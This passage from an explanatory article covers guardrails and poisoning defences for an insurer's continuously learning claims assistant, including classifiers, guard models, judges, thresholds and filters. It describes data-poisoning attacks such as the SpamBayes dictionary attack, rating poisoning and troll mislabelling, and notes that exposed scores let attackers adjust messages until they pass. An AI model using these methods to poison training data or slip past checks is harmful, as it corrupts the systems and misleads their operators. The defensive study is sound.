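| GPT-4o mini as a separate classifier | 99% | 95% | about 5% |
| GPT-4o with instructions to refuse | 97% | 94% | about 6% |
| Six examples | 63% | 94% | about 4% |
| Cosine similarity | 42% | 97% | about 1% |

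The last column can be calculated from the other two if exactly half of the prompts were off-topic. The trained classifiers caught about as many off-topic prompts as the language models did, but wrongly rejected far fewer on-topic ones. They took about 0.03 seconds per pair on an older graphics processor. GovTech has used the check internally since September 2024, usually with a rejection threshold between 0.4 and 0.6.

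### What synthetic examples leave out

GPT-4o wrote both the training data and the test prompts behind the 99% figure. When Llama 3.1 405B wrote the test prompts, the cross-encoder caught 94% of off-topic ones and the bi-encoder 90%. That order reversed on three existing collections of harmful requests, with each request paired with a random system prompt. The cross-encoder caught 74% to 83% of these and the bi-encoder 86% to 99%. Harmful requests aren't typical off-topic messages, but the insurer shouldn't expect 99% on its own traffic.

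A fourth test is harder to interpret. It paired both attempts to bypass a model's rules and harmless prompts with random system prompts, so most of the harmless prompts were probably off-topic too. Rejecting them still counted as a mistake.

Synthetic test data can also favour particular models. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems that detect harmful or manipulative text. In the first run, a small model from the French company Mistral detected about 97% of harmful requests, far more than any other system. A related Mistral model had written 380 of the 1,100 harmful requests. After the researchers had a different model reword those 380, the small model's overall rate fell to 94%, while the other systems' rates hardly changed. The 3-point overall drop is equivalent to about 9 points on the reworded requests alone.

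For the insurer, the larger problem is that language models seldom write like a customer in a hurry, and even less often produce text like the output of a failing mail gateway. The labels can also be wrong, because each one comes from the generator's instructions, and nobody may have checked the output against them. Unlike GovTech's new assistants, the insurer has years of old emails. Staff can label a sample of these and use synthetic prompts to fill the gaps for rare kinds of message, but the final test should use only real emails.

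### Learning from valid inputs only

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, May 2026) describes a newer method that works without anyone having to imagine bad messages. It learns what valid texts look like inside a language model and rejects texts that look different.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates these numbers into thousands of features. Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to recognisable ideas, such as business acquisitions. The method averages each feature over the whole text, drops those common in all kinds of text, and keeps the ten strongest in each layer.

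It then uses the valid texts to count how often feature $i$ in one layer occurs together with feature $j$ in the next. For one pair of neighbouring layers, let $n_{ij}$ be that count, $n_i$ the sum of the counts for feature $i$, and $F$ the number of features. The estimated probability that $j$ follows $i$ is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij} + c}{n_i + cF},$$

where the constant $c$ keeps unseen pairs from having a probability of zero. The score of a new text is the average of $-\log P_{ij}$ over its active pairs in all layers. Unfamiliar pairs raise the score, and the guardrail rejects the text if the score passes a threshold.

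Shaheen and Mendelson used Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They compared the method with an existing one that fine-tunes a model on valid texts and measures how much more probable a new text becomes. The table shows how many valid texts each method would reject with the threshold set to catch 95% of the others:

| Valid texts | Texts to reject | New method, 2B | New method, 9B | Existing method, 2B |
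|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs from a reasoning test | 3% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews | 62% | 34% | 0.7% |
| News on one topic | News on three other topics | 3–51% | 31–59% | 67–80% |
| Five kinds of request to a digital assistant | Two other kinds | 15% | 32% | 15% |
| 150 kinds of request | Requests of none of these kinds | 83% | 48% | 56% |

The new method was much better than the existing one at separating news topics, but much worse when the two sets of texts were very different. Some of its apparent mistakes are reasonable, such as accepting technology stories about Intel's profits after training on business news. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the poor result on the 150 kinds of request to features that are too coarse to separate such specific tasks. The breadth of the valid set may also have contributed, since it ranged from banking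 to mechanical instructions and was more varied than an insurer's claims.

Even so, a 15% false rejection rate would reject about 1,500 of the insurer's valid messages a day. The GovTech classifier's 1% rate is far lower, but it comes from an easier test, and nobody has run the two methods on the same data. The GovTech method needs a written purpose and a model that can generate examples of misuse, so it works before launch. The valid-only method needs a large set of valid messages and access to a model's internal numbers, but it might catch misuse that nobody anticipated.

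The insurer could start with a GovTech-style classifier and record the valid-only score alongside it, but not use that score to reject messages until staff have compared the two on real ones. People must check the valid examples, because if the insurer automatically collects whatever passes the guardrail, each bad message that gets through makes similar messages look more normal.

### Guard models

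Guard models are language models that companies train to flag harmful or prohibited text in many applications. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example from IBM, trained on both human-labelled and synthetic examples. The model covered risks such as violence, profanity and attempts to bypass a model's rules, and users could add their own. On tests of harmful content it reached an AUC of 0.871, meaning it gave a random harmful text a higher score than a random harmless one about 87% of the time.

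IBM has since improved its handling of users' own criteria. According to IBM Research (2026), version 4.1, released in April, scored 0.844 on a test of checking several written constraints at once, up from 0.458 for version 3.3. Its combined score for general safety fell from 0.81 to 0.79.

A more recent model is Shieldstral, which Mistral released in August 2026 as a free download. The operator writes a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and the model calculates a score from its raw values for the two possible answers:

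$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}.$$

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail model with 3 billion parameters, trained on about 54 million examples. Many examples pair the same text with two similar questions, only one of which has the answer yes, so that the model learns to answer the specific question instead of flagging anything unpleasant. Its average F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms, was 84.9% on text safety tests, the same as for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which has 20 billion parameters. On policies unlike those in its training data, Shieldstral scored 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for the OpenAI model, which is slower because it reasons at length before answering.

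Those unfamiliar policies still concerned harms such as kidnapping and identity theft. It is not yet known whether Shieldstral can recognise an incomplete claim for a suitcase. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B* may suit the insurer better, because NVIDIA designed it to check whether a conversation stays on topic as well as whether it is safe.

Guard models can also reject valid claims that contain alarming words. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested several guard models on harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of the questions, and a Granite Guardian model with 2 billion parameters flagged 72%. A guard model might also flag a claim from a customer whose dog attacked a suitcase. If the insurer uses one to catch abuse, it should send flagged claims to staff instead of refusing them.

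### A language model as judge

The slowest check is to ask a general language model whether the message matches the specification. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes such a check at a database of protein structures. Before searching its documents, the help desk makes a short call to a language model, which accepts greetings and questions about submitting structures and rejects sales pitches and job applications.

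A judge can choose among three answers instead of yes or no: within the domain, outside it but related, and unrelated. Lei and colleagues used such a judge to choose questions for *OffTopicEval*. The insurer could use the second answer for messages about its other business, such as a question about car insurance, and send the customer to the right department.

The guard model Qwen3Guard detected 94.9% of harmful requests in Waibl and colleagues' test and took 0.19 seconds per prompt. The best general models did about as well, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b detecting 93.5% in 0.72 seconds. Both Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b made almost no false alarms, but the researchers had excluded borderline prompts. The median general model wrongly flagged 14% of harmless requests that had the form of an attack, compared with 50% for the median specialised detector.

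To save time, the insurer can use the judge only when the classifier is unsure. If that happens for 5% of messages and the judge takes 0.72 seconds, the average delay rises by less than 0.04 seconds.

Judges still make mistakes with long policies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,000 conversations and policies of about 20 rules each, and asked which rules each conversation had broken. GPT-5.5, the best model, found exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when some rules created exceptions to others, and 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts. Because one mistake makes the whole set wrong, accuracy per rule is higher, at about 97%, 95% and 90% if mistakes on different rules are independent. The insurer should therefore ask the judge one short question at a time and leave dates, amounts and exceptions to ordinary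 software wherever it can.

### When to reject a message

Any check that produces a probability needs a threshold. Let $p$ be the probability that a message is bad, $R$ the cost of a false rejection and $M$ the cost of a miss. Rejecting the message costs $(1-p)R$ on average, because rejection does harm only if the message is valid. Accepting it costs $pM$. Rejection is cheaper when $(1-p)R < pM$, or

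$$p > \frac{R}{R+M}.$$

This is a form of the reject option, which C. K. Chow worked out in 1957 for character-recognition machines. If a false rejection costs $5 of staff time and a miss costs $200, the insurer should divert any message with more than a 2.4% chance (5/205) of being malformed, even one that is 97% likely to be valid.

The threshold depends heavily on what happens after a rejection. If the insurer refuses the claim outright, and refusing a valid claim costs $120 as before, the threshold rises to 120/320, or 37.5%.

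When both responses are available, the insurer needs two thresholds. Suppose a referral costs $6 whether or not the message is bad, and staff then always decide correctly. Accepting costs $200p$ and refusing costs $120(1-p)$. Accepting is cheapest when $p$ is below 3%, referring between 3% and 95%, and refusing above 95%.

$M$ must be an average over all messages that count as bad. In the paired-input test, a damaged message cost only about $4 on average because the assistant handled most of them correctly, so sending every damaged message to staff at $6 each would lose money. The $200 figure is right only if "bad" means a message that would cause an overpayment. If the assistant also learns from the message, $M$ should include the cost of later errors that result.

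### How many rejections are right

Suppose 1% of the day's 10,000 messages are bad, and the guardrail catches 95% of those but also rejects 2% of valid messages. It correctly rejects 95 of the 100 bad messages and wrongly rejects 198 of the 9,900 valid ones. Only 95 of its 293 rejections, or about a third, are right. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of bad messages, $t$ the share of those that the guardrail catches and $f$ its false rejection rate, the share of correct rejections is

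$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)f}.$$

A guardrail can be worth having even if two out of three of its rejections are wrong. The 100 bad messages would cost the insurer $20,000 a day without one. The guardrail reduces that to $1,990, made up of $1,000 for the 5 bad messages it misses and $990 for the 198 good ones it rejects, at $5 each. But if the insurer refused those 198 claims outright, at $120 each, the false rejections would cost $23,760 and the insurer would be better off without the guardrail.

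GovTech's results come from tests with equal numbers of on-topic and off-topic prompts. By the same formula, if 3% of the insurer's messages are off-topic, the share of rejections that are right would fall from 99% to about 75% for the cross-encoder and from 95% to about 37% for GPT-4o mini.

### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

The threshold rule works only if the guardrail's probabilities are calibrated. For example, about 2.4% of the messages it rates as 2.4% likely to be bad must actually be bad. A model can rank messages perfectly from most to least suspicious and still fail this test. If it gives a probability of 1% to a group of messages of which 10% are bad, the rule accepts them all at an average cost of $20 per message, when rejecting them would cost $4.50.

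Many guard models are too confident. Lek and colleagues found that the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 13.8 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 8.8 for their own model, LLaDA-Guard, which had the smallest gap. Both gaps are much larger than the 2.4% threshold, though the error near that threshold could be smaller. Mistral describes Shieldstral's scores as calibrated in its announcement, *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), but Calvi and colleagues report no measure of calibration in their main results.

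The share of bad examples in the training data causes another error, which is easier to correct. A classifier that learned from equal numbers of good and bad messages produces probabilities suited to traffic in which half of all messages are bad. If $q$ is its score and $\pi$ the real share of bad messages, the corrected probability $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

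With $\pi$ at 1%, a score of 50% means a 1% probability that the message is bad, and the score must exceed 71% for that probability to exceed 2.4%. If the insurer compared the uncorrected score with 2.4%, it would reject messages with about a 1 in 4,000 chance of being bad.

The correction assumes that the scores were calibrated on the training mixture and that only the proportions have changed. Real bad messages may also differ in kind from those used in training, so staff should label a sample of live messages from each range of scores and compare the results with the corrected probabilities.

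### What the customer receives

When the guardrail stops the suitcase claim, the reply could be, "Your message seems to have been cut off, and we can't see the repair cost. How much was it?" The reply should also explain how to reach a person. The insurer should keep the date of the first message, so that a customer who has to write twice doesn't miss the deadline for claims.

The system should redirect a user who sends an off-topic message, without answering even part of it. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software*, a paper from January 2026, points out that advice outside a system's purpose can break professional or regulatory rules even when it is correct. If a customer asks the claims assistant whether to see a doctor about a fall, the assistant should give the customer the number of a medical helpline.

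Customers should see the reason for a rejection but not the score. Mistral's documentation for one of its older moderation services shows a rejection that contains the category, the score of 0.3 and the threshold of 0.1. These details are useful in the insurer's log, but an attacker could use them to adjust a message until it passes.

If each new version of a bad message has an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one of ten attempts will pass about 40% of the time. This is another reason to give customers only one chance to rephrase before the claim goes to staff.

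### When the guardrail itself fails

Sooner or later a check will crash, time out or return something unreadable, so the insurer has to decide in advance how the system will respond. Letting messages through unchecked removes the protection, and an attacker may try to cause an outage for that reason, while rejecting every message stops all claims. For the claims assistant, the safest response is to confirm receipt of each message and queue it, with no automatic payment until the check works again or a person has decided the claim. At 10,000 messages a day, a one-hour outage adds about 400 to the queue, so staff need a way to find urgent ones.

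Failures can be hard to notice. The sample code on Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* page looks for "yes" and "no" among the model's 20 most likely answers. If it finds neither, it gives both the same default value, which produces a score of exactly 0.5. The code flags only scores above 0.5, so the message passes as safe. This should rarely happen with a model that has learned to answer yes or no, but it is the same kind of mistake as Google's error code of −1, which looked like a valid value. A missing result should have its own status, and the insurer should raise an alarm when that status becomes common.

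### Unequal rejection

A guardrail that rejects one group's valid messages more often than another's has a design fault, even if its overall false rejection rate is low. Shaheen and Mendelson warn of this risk for their own method, and Mistral warns that Shieldstral's reliability varies between languages. The insurer should measure each check's false rejection rate separately for every identifiable group, for instance by language, age band or whether the customer used the form or email. Each group's overall rate would show a gap but not which check causes it.

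When a guardrail rejects valid input, the cause is often an ordinary design choice. A schema may require a surname from customers who have only one name. A date check may parse 03/05 as 5 March when the customer meant 3 May, and so place the damage before the policy began. A similarity check may flag second-language writers as unusual because nearly all of its valid examples come from native speakers.

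A judge's instructions can have the same effect. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) contains a prompt that tells GPT-4o to treat a question as out of domain if it differs from the examples in "topic, goal, or phrasing", or if the match is unclear. This rule may suit a system that faces many attacks, but at the insurer it would penalise customers who describe a broken suitcase in unusual words.

The insurer can try to close the gap by repairing the check that causes it. It can accept single names, ask for the month in words, add valid claims from second-language writers to the comparison set, and remove phrasing as a criterion from the judge's instructions. Raising the threshold for everyone would reduce false rejections in all groups, but it would let more bad messages through and might not close the gap. If a repair doesn't work, the insurer can stop that check from rejecting messages and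 use it only to decide which messages staff read first.

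## Choosing which accepted inputs the system may learn from

The guardrail determines whether the assistant may act on a message. A separate learning filter determines whether the message, the assistant's response and the customer's reaction may also enter the nightly update. The filter can be much stricter than the guardrail, because customers don't notice when the insurer pays a claim but leaves it out of training, whereas they have to wait or write again if the guardrail turns away a valid claim.

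The assistant usually loses little as well, because common claims resemble each other. Suppose the costs of wheel repairs have a standard deviation of $20. The average of 400 repairs has a standard error of $1, and the average of a random 100 of them has a standard error of $2, so discarding three-quarters of the data adds only $1 to the standard error. By contrast, a single bad claim of $1,000 in the running-average example caused $900 in overpayments. If leaving out a valid example costs $1, then under the guardrail's threshold rule the insurer should leave out any example with more than about a 0.1% chance of being that bad.

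Few unchecked examples can meet such a standard, so the learning filter should exclude an example unless there is a good reason to include it, such as a matching invoice or a decision that staff have confirmed. If staff confirm 200 claims a day, the assistant still gets about 6,000 reliable examples a month.

### What a strict filter loses

This argument assumes that the filter discards valid examples roughly at random, but real filters mostly discard unusual ones. Suppose the filter admits only wheel repairs within $20 of the current $40 average. If repair shops raise their prices to $70, the filter will exclude almost every honest new claim and the average will stay near $40. Discarding a valid example also matters more when claims are rare. If the insurer receives three claims a month for damaged violins, discarding one removes a third of that month's evidence about them.

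An overly strict filter can even help an attacker. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) gives an example in which every honest input has a length of 1. A filter that accepts only shorter inputs excludes all of them, so the attacker's examples alone determine what the system learns. In the paper's experiments, where attackers supplied 10% of the examples, the error rate was usually lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of the honest ones. These classifiers started untrained, so they needed data more than the insurer's working assistant does. The insurer can probably be stricter with common claims, but not with rare ones.

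It is better to have someone look at unusual examples. Each week, staff could check every excluded violin claim and a random sample of 20 excluded wheel claims. If most of the wheel claims are valid $70 repairs, the filter needs new limits. The insurer should also record the share of each type of claim that the filter excludes, because a sudden rise means that either the messages or the world has changed.

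### Waiting, and limiting each source

The simplest defence is to wait before learning from accepted examples. The insurer can hold them for 14 days in quarantine, a store that the nightly update can't read. By then an invoice may have arrived, a customer may have complained, or someone may have found the fault in the mail gateway. In the earlier example, the quarantine would give the insurer about 20 nights to notice the broken gateway instead of six, and it could delete the most recent 14 nights' examples before the system learned from them.

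The assistant then reacts to a real price change two weeks late. Waiting also helps only if somebody checks the held examples against the evidence that arrives in the meantime. Otherwise the same bad examples enter the update two weeks later.

Limiting how many inputs the system learns from per user makes deliberate poisoning harder. If the insurer learns from at most two claims per customer per month, an attacker who wants to insert 200 poisoned ratings in a month, the number in the standard *LLM Hypnosis* test, needs 100 customer accounts. The limit also reduces what the assistant learns from honest customers who claim often, such as a travel company, but it doesn't affect their payments.

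Such a limit wouldn't stop the gateway fault, because each garbled message comes from a different customer. The insurer should also limit how many examples share a mail gateway, a repair shop or an unusual feature such as ending in the middle of a word.

### Helpers and trolls

Limits treat all users alike. The insurer could instead estimate how reliable each user is. Researchers at Meta tested this approach in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022). They simulated users who each supplied about ten short texts and labelled them safe or unsafe. Helpers labelled their texts correctly, while ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. The researchers trained a classifier on 200 of these texts, used 24 more to decide when to stop training, and tested it on 1,000 correctly labelled texts.

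All the main filters began by looking for suspicious labels. The researchers divided the training texts into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and compared its predictions for the remaining part with the users' labels. They repeated this for every part and then used the disagreements in different ways:

- Per-example removal dropped every text whose label disagreed with the prediction.
- Per-user removal dropped all texts from users with too many disagreements.
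- Combined removal dropped the worst users entirely, then dropped the other users' suspicious texts.
- Soft removal gave each text a score and dropped those with low scores.

The score for soft removal was

$$\alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,g.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability that the model gave to the user's label for text $x$, $g$ is the average of $f$ over the same user's other texts, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between $f$ and $g$. A doubtful label could therefore be kept if it came from a reliable user.

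The table gives the classifier's error rate, with safe and unsafe texts counting equally. In the last two columns, half of the users were trolls.

| Filter | Helpers only | Ordinary trolls | Trolls who labelled unsafe text safe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Per-example removal | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Per-user removal | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Combined removal | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Soft removal | 4% | 15% | 30% |
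| Perfect removal | 4% | 8% | 5% |

With ordinary trolls, judging both users and examples reduced the error from 31% to 12%. Per-user removal did worse because it missed some trolls and discarded the correct labels of those it caught. Only 54% of the examples that the combined method removed were bad, but the drop in error still supports the case for a strict filter. Even perfect removal left an error of 8%, twice the rate with helpers only, because there were few examples to begin with and removal left the classifier with even fewer to learn from.

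In the last column, the trolls supplied only unsafe text that was hard to recognise, and always labelled it safe. Combined removal raised the error from 21% to 28%, and the other three filters raised it further. Per-example removal found only 12% of the bad examples, and 71% of what it dropped was good. One likely reason is that the checking models had learned from the false labels, so they could treat a helper's correct "unsafe" label as wrong. Ju and colleagues also point out that the data contained no correctly labelled examples of these difficult texts. Neither explanation fully accounts for the result of per-user removal, which found 63% of the bad examples and dropped no good ones, yet produced the highest error.

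The insurer could have the same problem even without trolls. If the gateway cuts off many messages and the assistant pays the full price on most of them, the occasional clerk who enters the correct $40 will be in the minority. A filter that removes examples that disagree with the majority may discard the clerk's correction and keep the errors. The filter should compare new examples with claims that staff have checked, including some cut-off ones, as well as with other incoming data.

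The trolls in this study were simulated, and few companies will find that half of their users are hostile. The insurer updates its system nightly, so it most needs to know whether errors would grow or shrink over repeated updates. Ju and colleagues leave this open because they filtered and trained only once.

### What real users sent to BlenderBot 3

Data from a real chatbot suggests that bad input is common and that some users supply much more of it than others. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot that Meta opened to adults in the United States. Paid online workers judged 31% of a sample of user messages to be bad, for example because they were off topic, nonsensical or rude. They judged 42% of the bad messages, about 13% of all messages in the sample, to be rude or inappropriate. Users who sent one unsafe message were more likely than others to send another.

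The users' ratings were also unreliable. Three workers judged each reply, and the group's verdict was "dislike" if any of them disliked it. By this standard, the workers agreed with 70% of the users' likes and 79% of their dislikes. The rule lowered the measured agreement with likes and raised it with dislikes. Still, in a training set of every liked reply, about 30% of the examples would have been disliked by at least one of three careful readers. Users also rated only about 7% of the larger model's messages.

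Ju and colleagues tested soft removal on 527 user messages from 81 of these conversations. It identified bad messages better when it considered the user's other messages than when it judged each message alone. The researchers tested only detection and did not train a chatbot on the remaining messages.

A year later, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, trained a successor, BlenderBot 3x, on conversations and feedback from the public chatbot. They used methods intended to learn from helpful users and ignore those trying to trick it. People preferred the new version, and it gave safer replies in difficult situations. A chatbot can therefore improve by learning from a public that includes hostile users. But Meta trained these models in large batches instead of updating them continuously, so it had time to examine the data first.

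### Testing an example's effect before accepting it

Judging a label or a user is an indirect way to predict harm. A more direct method is to train with and without an example and compare the results. Nelson and colleagues, whose dictionary attack disabled the SpamBayes filter, proposed this as a defence and called it Reject On Negative Impact. For each new message, they did the following:

1. They drew a small training set of 20 messages and a validation set of 50 from the existing mail.
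2. They trained one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. They counted how many more mistakes the second filter made on the validation set.
4. They repeated this with five different draws and excluded the new message if it did substantial harm on average.

The training sets were kept small because the effect of one message is visible among 20 but would disappear among 10,000. Each dictionary attack message reduced the number of correctly recognised legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average. None of the 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A limit between these figures excluded every attack message and no ordinary spam, though Nelson and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary.

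The method failed against the narrower attack on a single expected message. Training on the attack messages did little harm to the classification of mail in the validation set, and that set could not include the message the attack was meant to block because it had not arrived yet.

Nelson and colleagues also tried training the filter on all the mail and adjusting its thresholds to fit the changed scores, but this worked less well than keeping the bad examples out. Legitimate mail no longer ended up in the spam folder, but the filter classified almost all spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training mail.

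Retraining a language model for every claim would take far too much computation, but the insurer can test groups of examples. It could divide the night's examples by source, run the update on copies of the model, leaving out a different group each time, and check whether any omission improves results on the validation claims. Grouping at random would spread the gateway's messages across all the groups and hide their effect. The validation claims must include wheel claims, both complete and cut off, or the test will miss the suitcase error just as Nelson and colleagues' test missed the narrow attack. They also can't come from the held-out test set, because a filter that selects examples by their effect on those cases would inflate the final test results.

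### When outlier filters stop an attack

Removing outliers takes much less computation. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri analysed when such filters work against an attacker who knows the data, the learning method and the filter. They studied a linear classifier that learns by the online gradient rule described earlier. The attacker wants to move its weights to a chosen target $\theta^*$.

They call poisoning rapid if the number of attack examples needed is at most about

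$$C\log\frac{\lVert\theta^*\rVert}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is how close the attacker wants to get and $C$ is a constant that depends on the filter and the learning rate. Because of the logarithm, halving the remaining distance takes only a fixed number of extra examples.

A filter that limits only the length of inputs always allows rapid poisoning, because the attacker can send short inputs that point in whatever direction moves the weights towards the target. A tighter limit makes each step smaller, which slows the attack but never makes it impossible.

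Other filters use the average input $\mu_+$ of one class and the average $\mu_-$ of the other. The centroid filter rejects an input that is too far from the average of its labelled class. The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two averages. For an input $x$ with label $y$, its score is

$$\left|(\mu_+ - \mu_-)\cdot(x - \mu_y)\right|,$$

and it rejects the input if the score is too high. This direction matters most because it is the one that separates the classes.

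Both filters allow rapid poisoning if they are loose enough to accept inputs close to zero. Such an input contains almost no evidence about its class, so an attacker can give it either label and point it in any direction. A tighter filter can prevent the attacker from reaching the target, however many examples they send, if every input it accepts pushes the weights away from the target.

Having a trusted person label the inputs can also block an attack, but only if correctly labelled inputs can't move the weights towards the target. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes worked even with correct labels.

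In experiments on four datasets, the slab filter gave the best protection and could block attacks while keeping 70% to 80% of the honest examples. Attackers did little harm on a medical dataset with nine features per example, where honest data quickly corrected the errors. On film reviews with 100 features, however, weak filters let them cause more errors than they had inserted examples.

Two invented tasks show why. In one, inputs have a single feature, and an attacker who adds one example for every ten honest ones can cause errors on at most 10% of the honest examples. In the other, inputs have 10,000 features, and each honest example contains information about only one of them. The same attacker can almost certainly cause errors on at least half of the first million honest examples. The insurer's rare claims resemble the second task, because most honest claims don't help correct an error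 about violins.

These results assume that the builder calculates the class averages from clean data that the attacker can't change. If the gateway had already been failing when the insurer chose its starting data, the filter would treat cut-off messages as normal. The analysis covers only linear classifiers, and the attacker in the experiments tried to reverse the whole classifier. Wang and colleagues leave neural networks and attacks on a single chosen case to later work.

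### Clipping and medians

Clipping keeps an extreme example but limits its influence, as the cap of $200 did for the running average. This loses less information than removing the example. When 5% of honest claims cost $400, the cap lowered the average from $100 to $90, while removing those claims would have lowered it to about $84. However, a cap has the same weakness as a length limit, because an attacker can send many false claims just below it.

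Another approach is to use a statistic that extreme values can't move far, such as the median, the middle value when all are in order. One false value can shift a mean by any amount if it is large enough, but the median stays within the range of the correct values as long as fewer than half are false. The garbled suitcase claim, which raised the average wheel repair cost by almost $7, would hardly have moved the median.

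*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to image classifiers that adapt while in use. Many of these classifiers rescale their internal numbers by the mean and variance of the current batch of images, so a few malicious images can change the answers for other people's images. MedBN replaces the mean with the median and measures the numbers' spread around it.

In one test, 40 of the 200 images in each batch were malicious, designed to make the classifier give a chosen wrong answer for one other image. The attack succeeded 84% of the time with the ordinary mean and 19% with the median. On a larger set of images with 10% malicious, using the median instead of the mean reduced the success rate from 98% to 0.4%. Without an attack, the median raised the error rate by 0.3 percentage points on the smaller set and 2.9 on the larger one.

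Park and colleagues also examined filters that exclude images on which the classifier is unsure. Malicious images made up 20% of the batch before filtering and at least 15% of what remained, because the classifier tended to be confident about them. The attackers in this experiment knew the model and the entire batch. Two of these kinds of filter did better in Su and colleagues' tests, where the attackers knew less. The insurer still shouldn't assume that a confident decision is safe to learn from.

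The median still moves when many values are false. If 20% of claims are falsely high, the median rises from the 50th to the 62.5th percentile of the genuine claims. It is also the wrong statistic for some purposes. Repair costs of $30, $35, $40, $45 and $400 have a median of $40 and a mean of $110. The median might be a sensible figure to suggest to a customer who leaves out the amount, but an insurer that set aside only $40 per claim would run out of money.

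### Guarantees against an attacker who adapts

The tests above used particular attacks, and a cleverer one might do more harm. A mathematical guarantee covers every attack that fits its assumptions. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) derived such a guarantee in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* for attackers who watch the system learn and choose each bad example accordingly.

Let $\theta$ be the current state of the system, $z$ the attacker's example, $\theta'$ the state after the next update, and $\ell(\theta)$ the harm done in state $\theta$. For any function $V$ of the state, the long-run average harm is at most

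$$\sup_{\theta,\,z}\;\mathbb{E}[V(\theta')] - V(\theta) + \ell(\theta),$$

where sup means the largest possible value. The reason is that rises and falls in $V$ cancel over a long period, so the average of the whole expression equals the average harm, which can't exceed the largest value. A well-chosen $V$ gives a tight limit and a poor one gives a limit too high to be useful.

The running average is simple enough to work out by hand. Let $e$ be the amount by which it exceeds the honest average of $100, $a$ the step size, $\varepsilon$ the chance that a claim is bad, and $z$ the amount by which a bad claim exceeds $100. After the next claim, the expected excess is $(1-a)e + a\varepsilon z$. If the harm is $e$ itself and $V(e) = e/a$, the expression becomes

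$$\frac{(1-a)e + a\varepsilon z}{a} - \frac{e}{a} + e = \varepsilon z.$$

If 5.6% of claims are bad and each is at most $1,000, the long-run average excess can't be more than about $50, whenever the attacker submits them. A cap of $200 lowers that limit to $5.60. The steady stream of maximum claims in the earlier calculation was therefore already the worst attack of this kind.

Bose and colleagues calculated such limits for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, including a simple model that predicts people's ratings of chatbot replies. They also used the limits to choose safer settings, such as the learning rate. In image tests with 1% to 5% of the examples poisoned, the attacks always did less harm than the calculated limit.

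The guarantee assumes that honest data keeps the same distribution, that every input stays within a known range, and that each example has the same fixed chance of being bad. The gateway fault breaks the last assumption if it suddenly damages every message from one region. The guarantee concerns a long-run average, so the harm on a particular day can be much greater. Bose and colleagues leave deep learning to future work, so the guarantee doesn't cover the insurer's language model.

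### Learning only from the result of a vote

Another guarantee does apply to language models but requires a different training method. In *Tuning without Peeking*, Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026) make small random changes to a model and compare the changed version with an earlier one. Training uses only the overall result of each comparison, so an individual user can influence the model only by changing which version wins.

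The guarantee assumes a majority vote between two versions, independent votes from $s$ users, and an attacker who can alter at most $m$ votes in each comparison. After $b$ comparisons, the stated limit on the probability that the attacker has changed the final model is

$$b\,\frac{2m+1}{\sqrt{2\pi s}}.$$

The formula appears somewhat too optimistic. Suppose 100 people each vote at random and an attacker who sees the votes can change one. The attacker can reverse the result whenever the new version has exactly 50 or 51 votes. This happens about 16% of the time, but the formula gives 12%. For larger $m$, the true figure can be nearly twice the stated limit.

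Even as stated, the guarantee needs a huge number of users. If the insurer collected 10,000 votes per comparison and an attacker altered ten, the limit would be 8.4% for one comparison and over 100% for 12, which guarantees nothing. Keeping it below 5% for 150 comparisons would take about 630 million votes per comparison. In the main experiments, Labiad and colleagues used 7,473 mathematics problems in place of users and often made 150 comparisons. At that number, the formula gives no protection against even one altered problem. Training did raise one model's score on separate problems from 80.0% to 83.6% after 300 comparisons.

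The limit applies to the worst case, in which honest voters are evenly split. If 55% of 10,000 customers prefer one version, an attacker would have to switch about 500 votes to reverse the result. A vote therefore protects well against a few hostile users when one version is clearly more popular, but not against a mistake that most users welcome, such as an overpayment.

### Cursor and the cost of ignoring failures

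A filter can also create a new problem, as the makers of the coding tool Cursor discovered. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how they train Composer, a model that writes and edits software. They collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, convert users' reactions into rewards, and adjust all of the model's weights. If the new version passes a set of tests, they release it. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can receive several new versions in a day.

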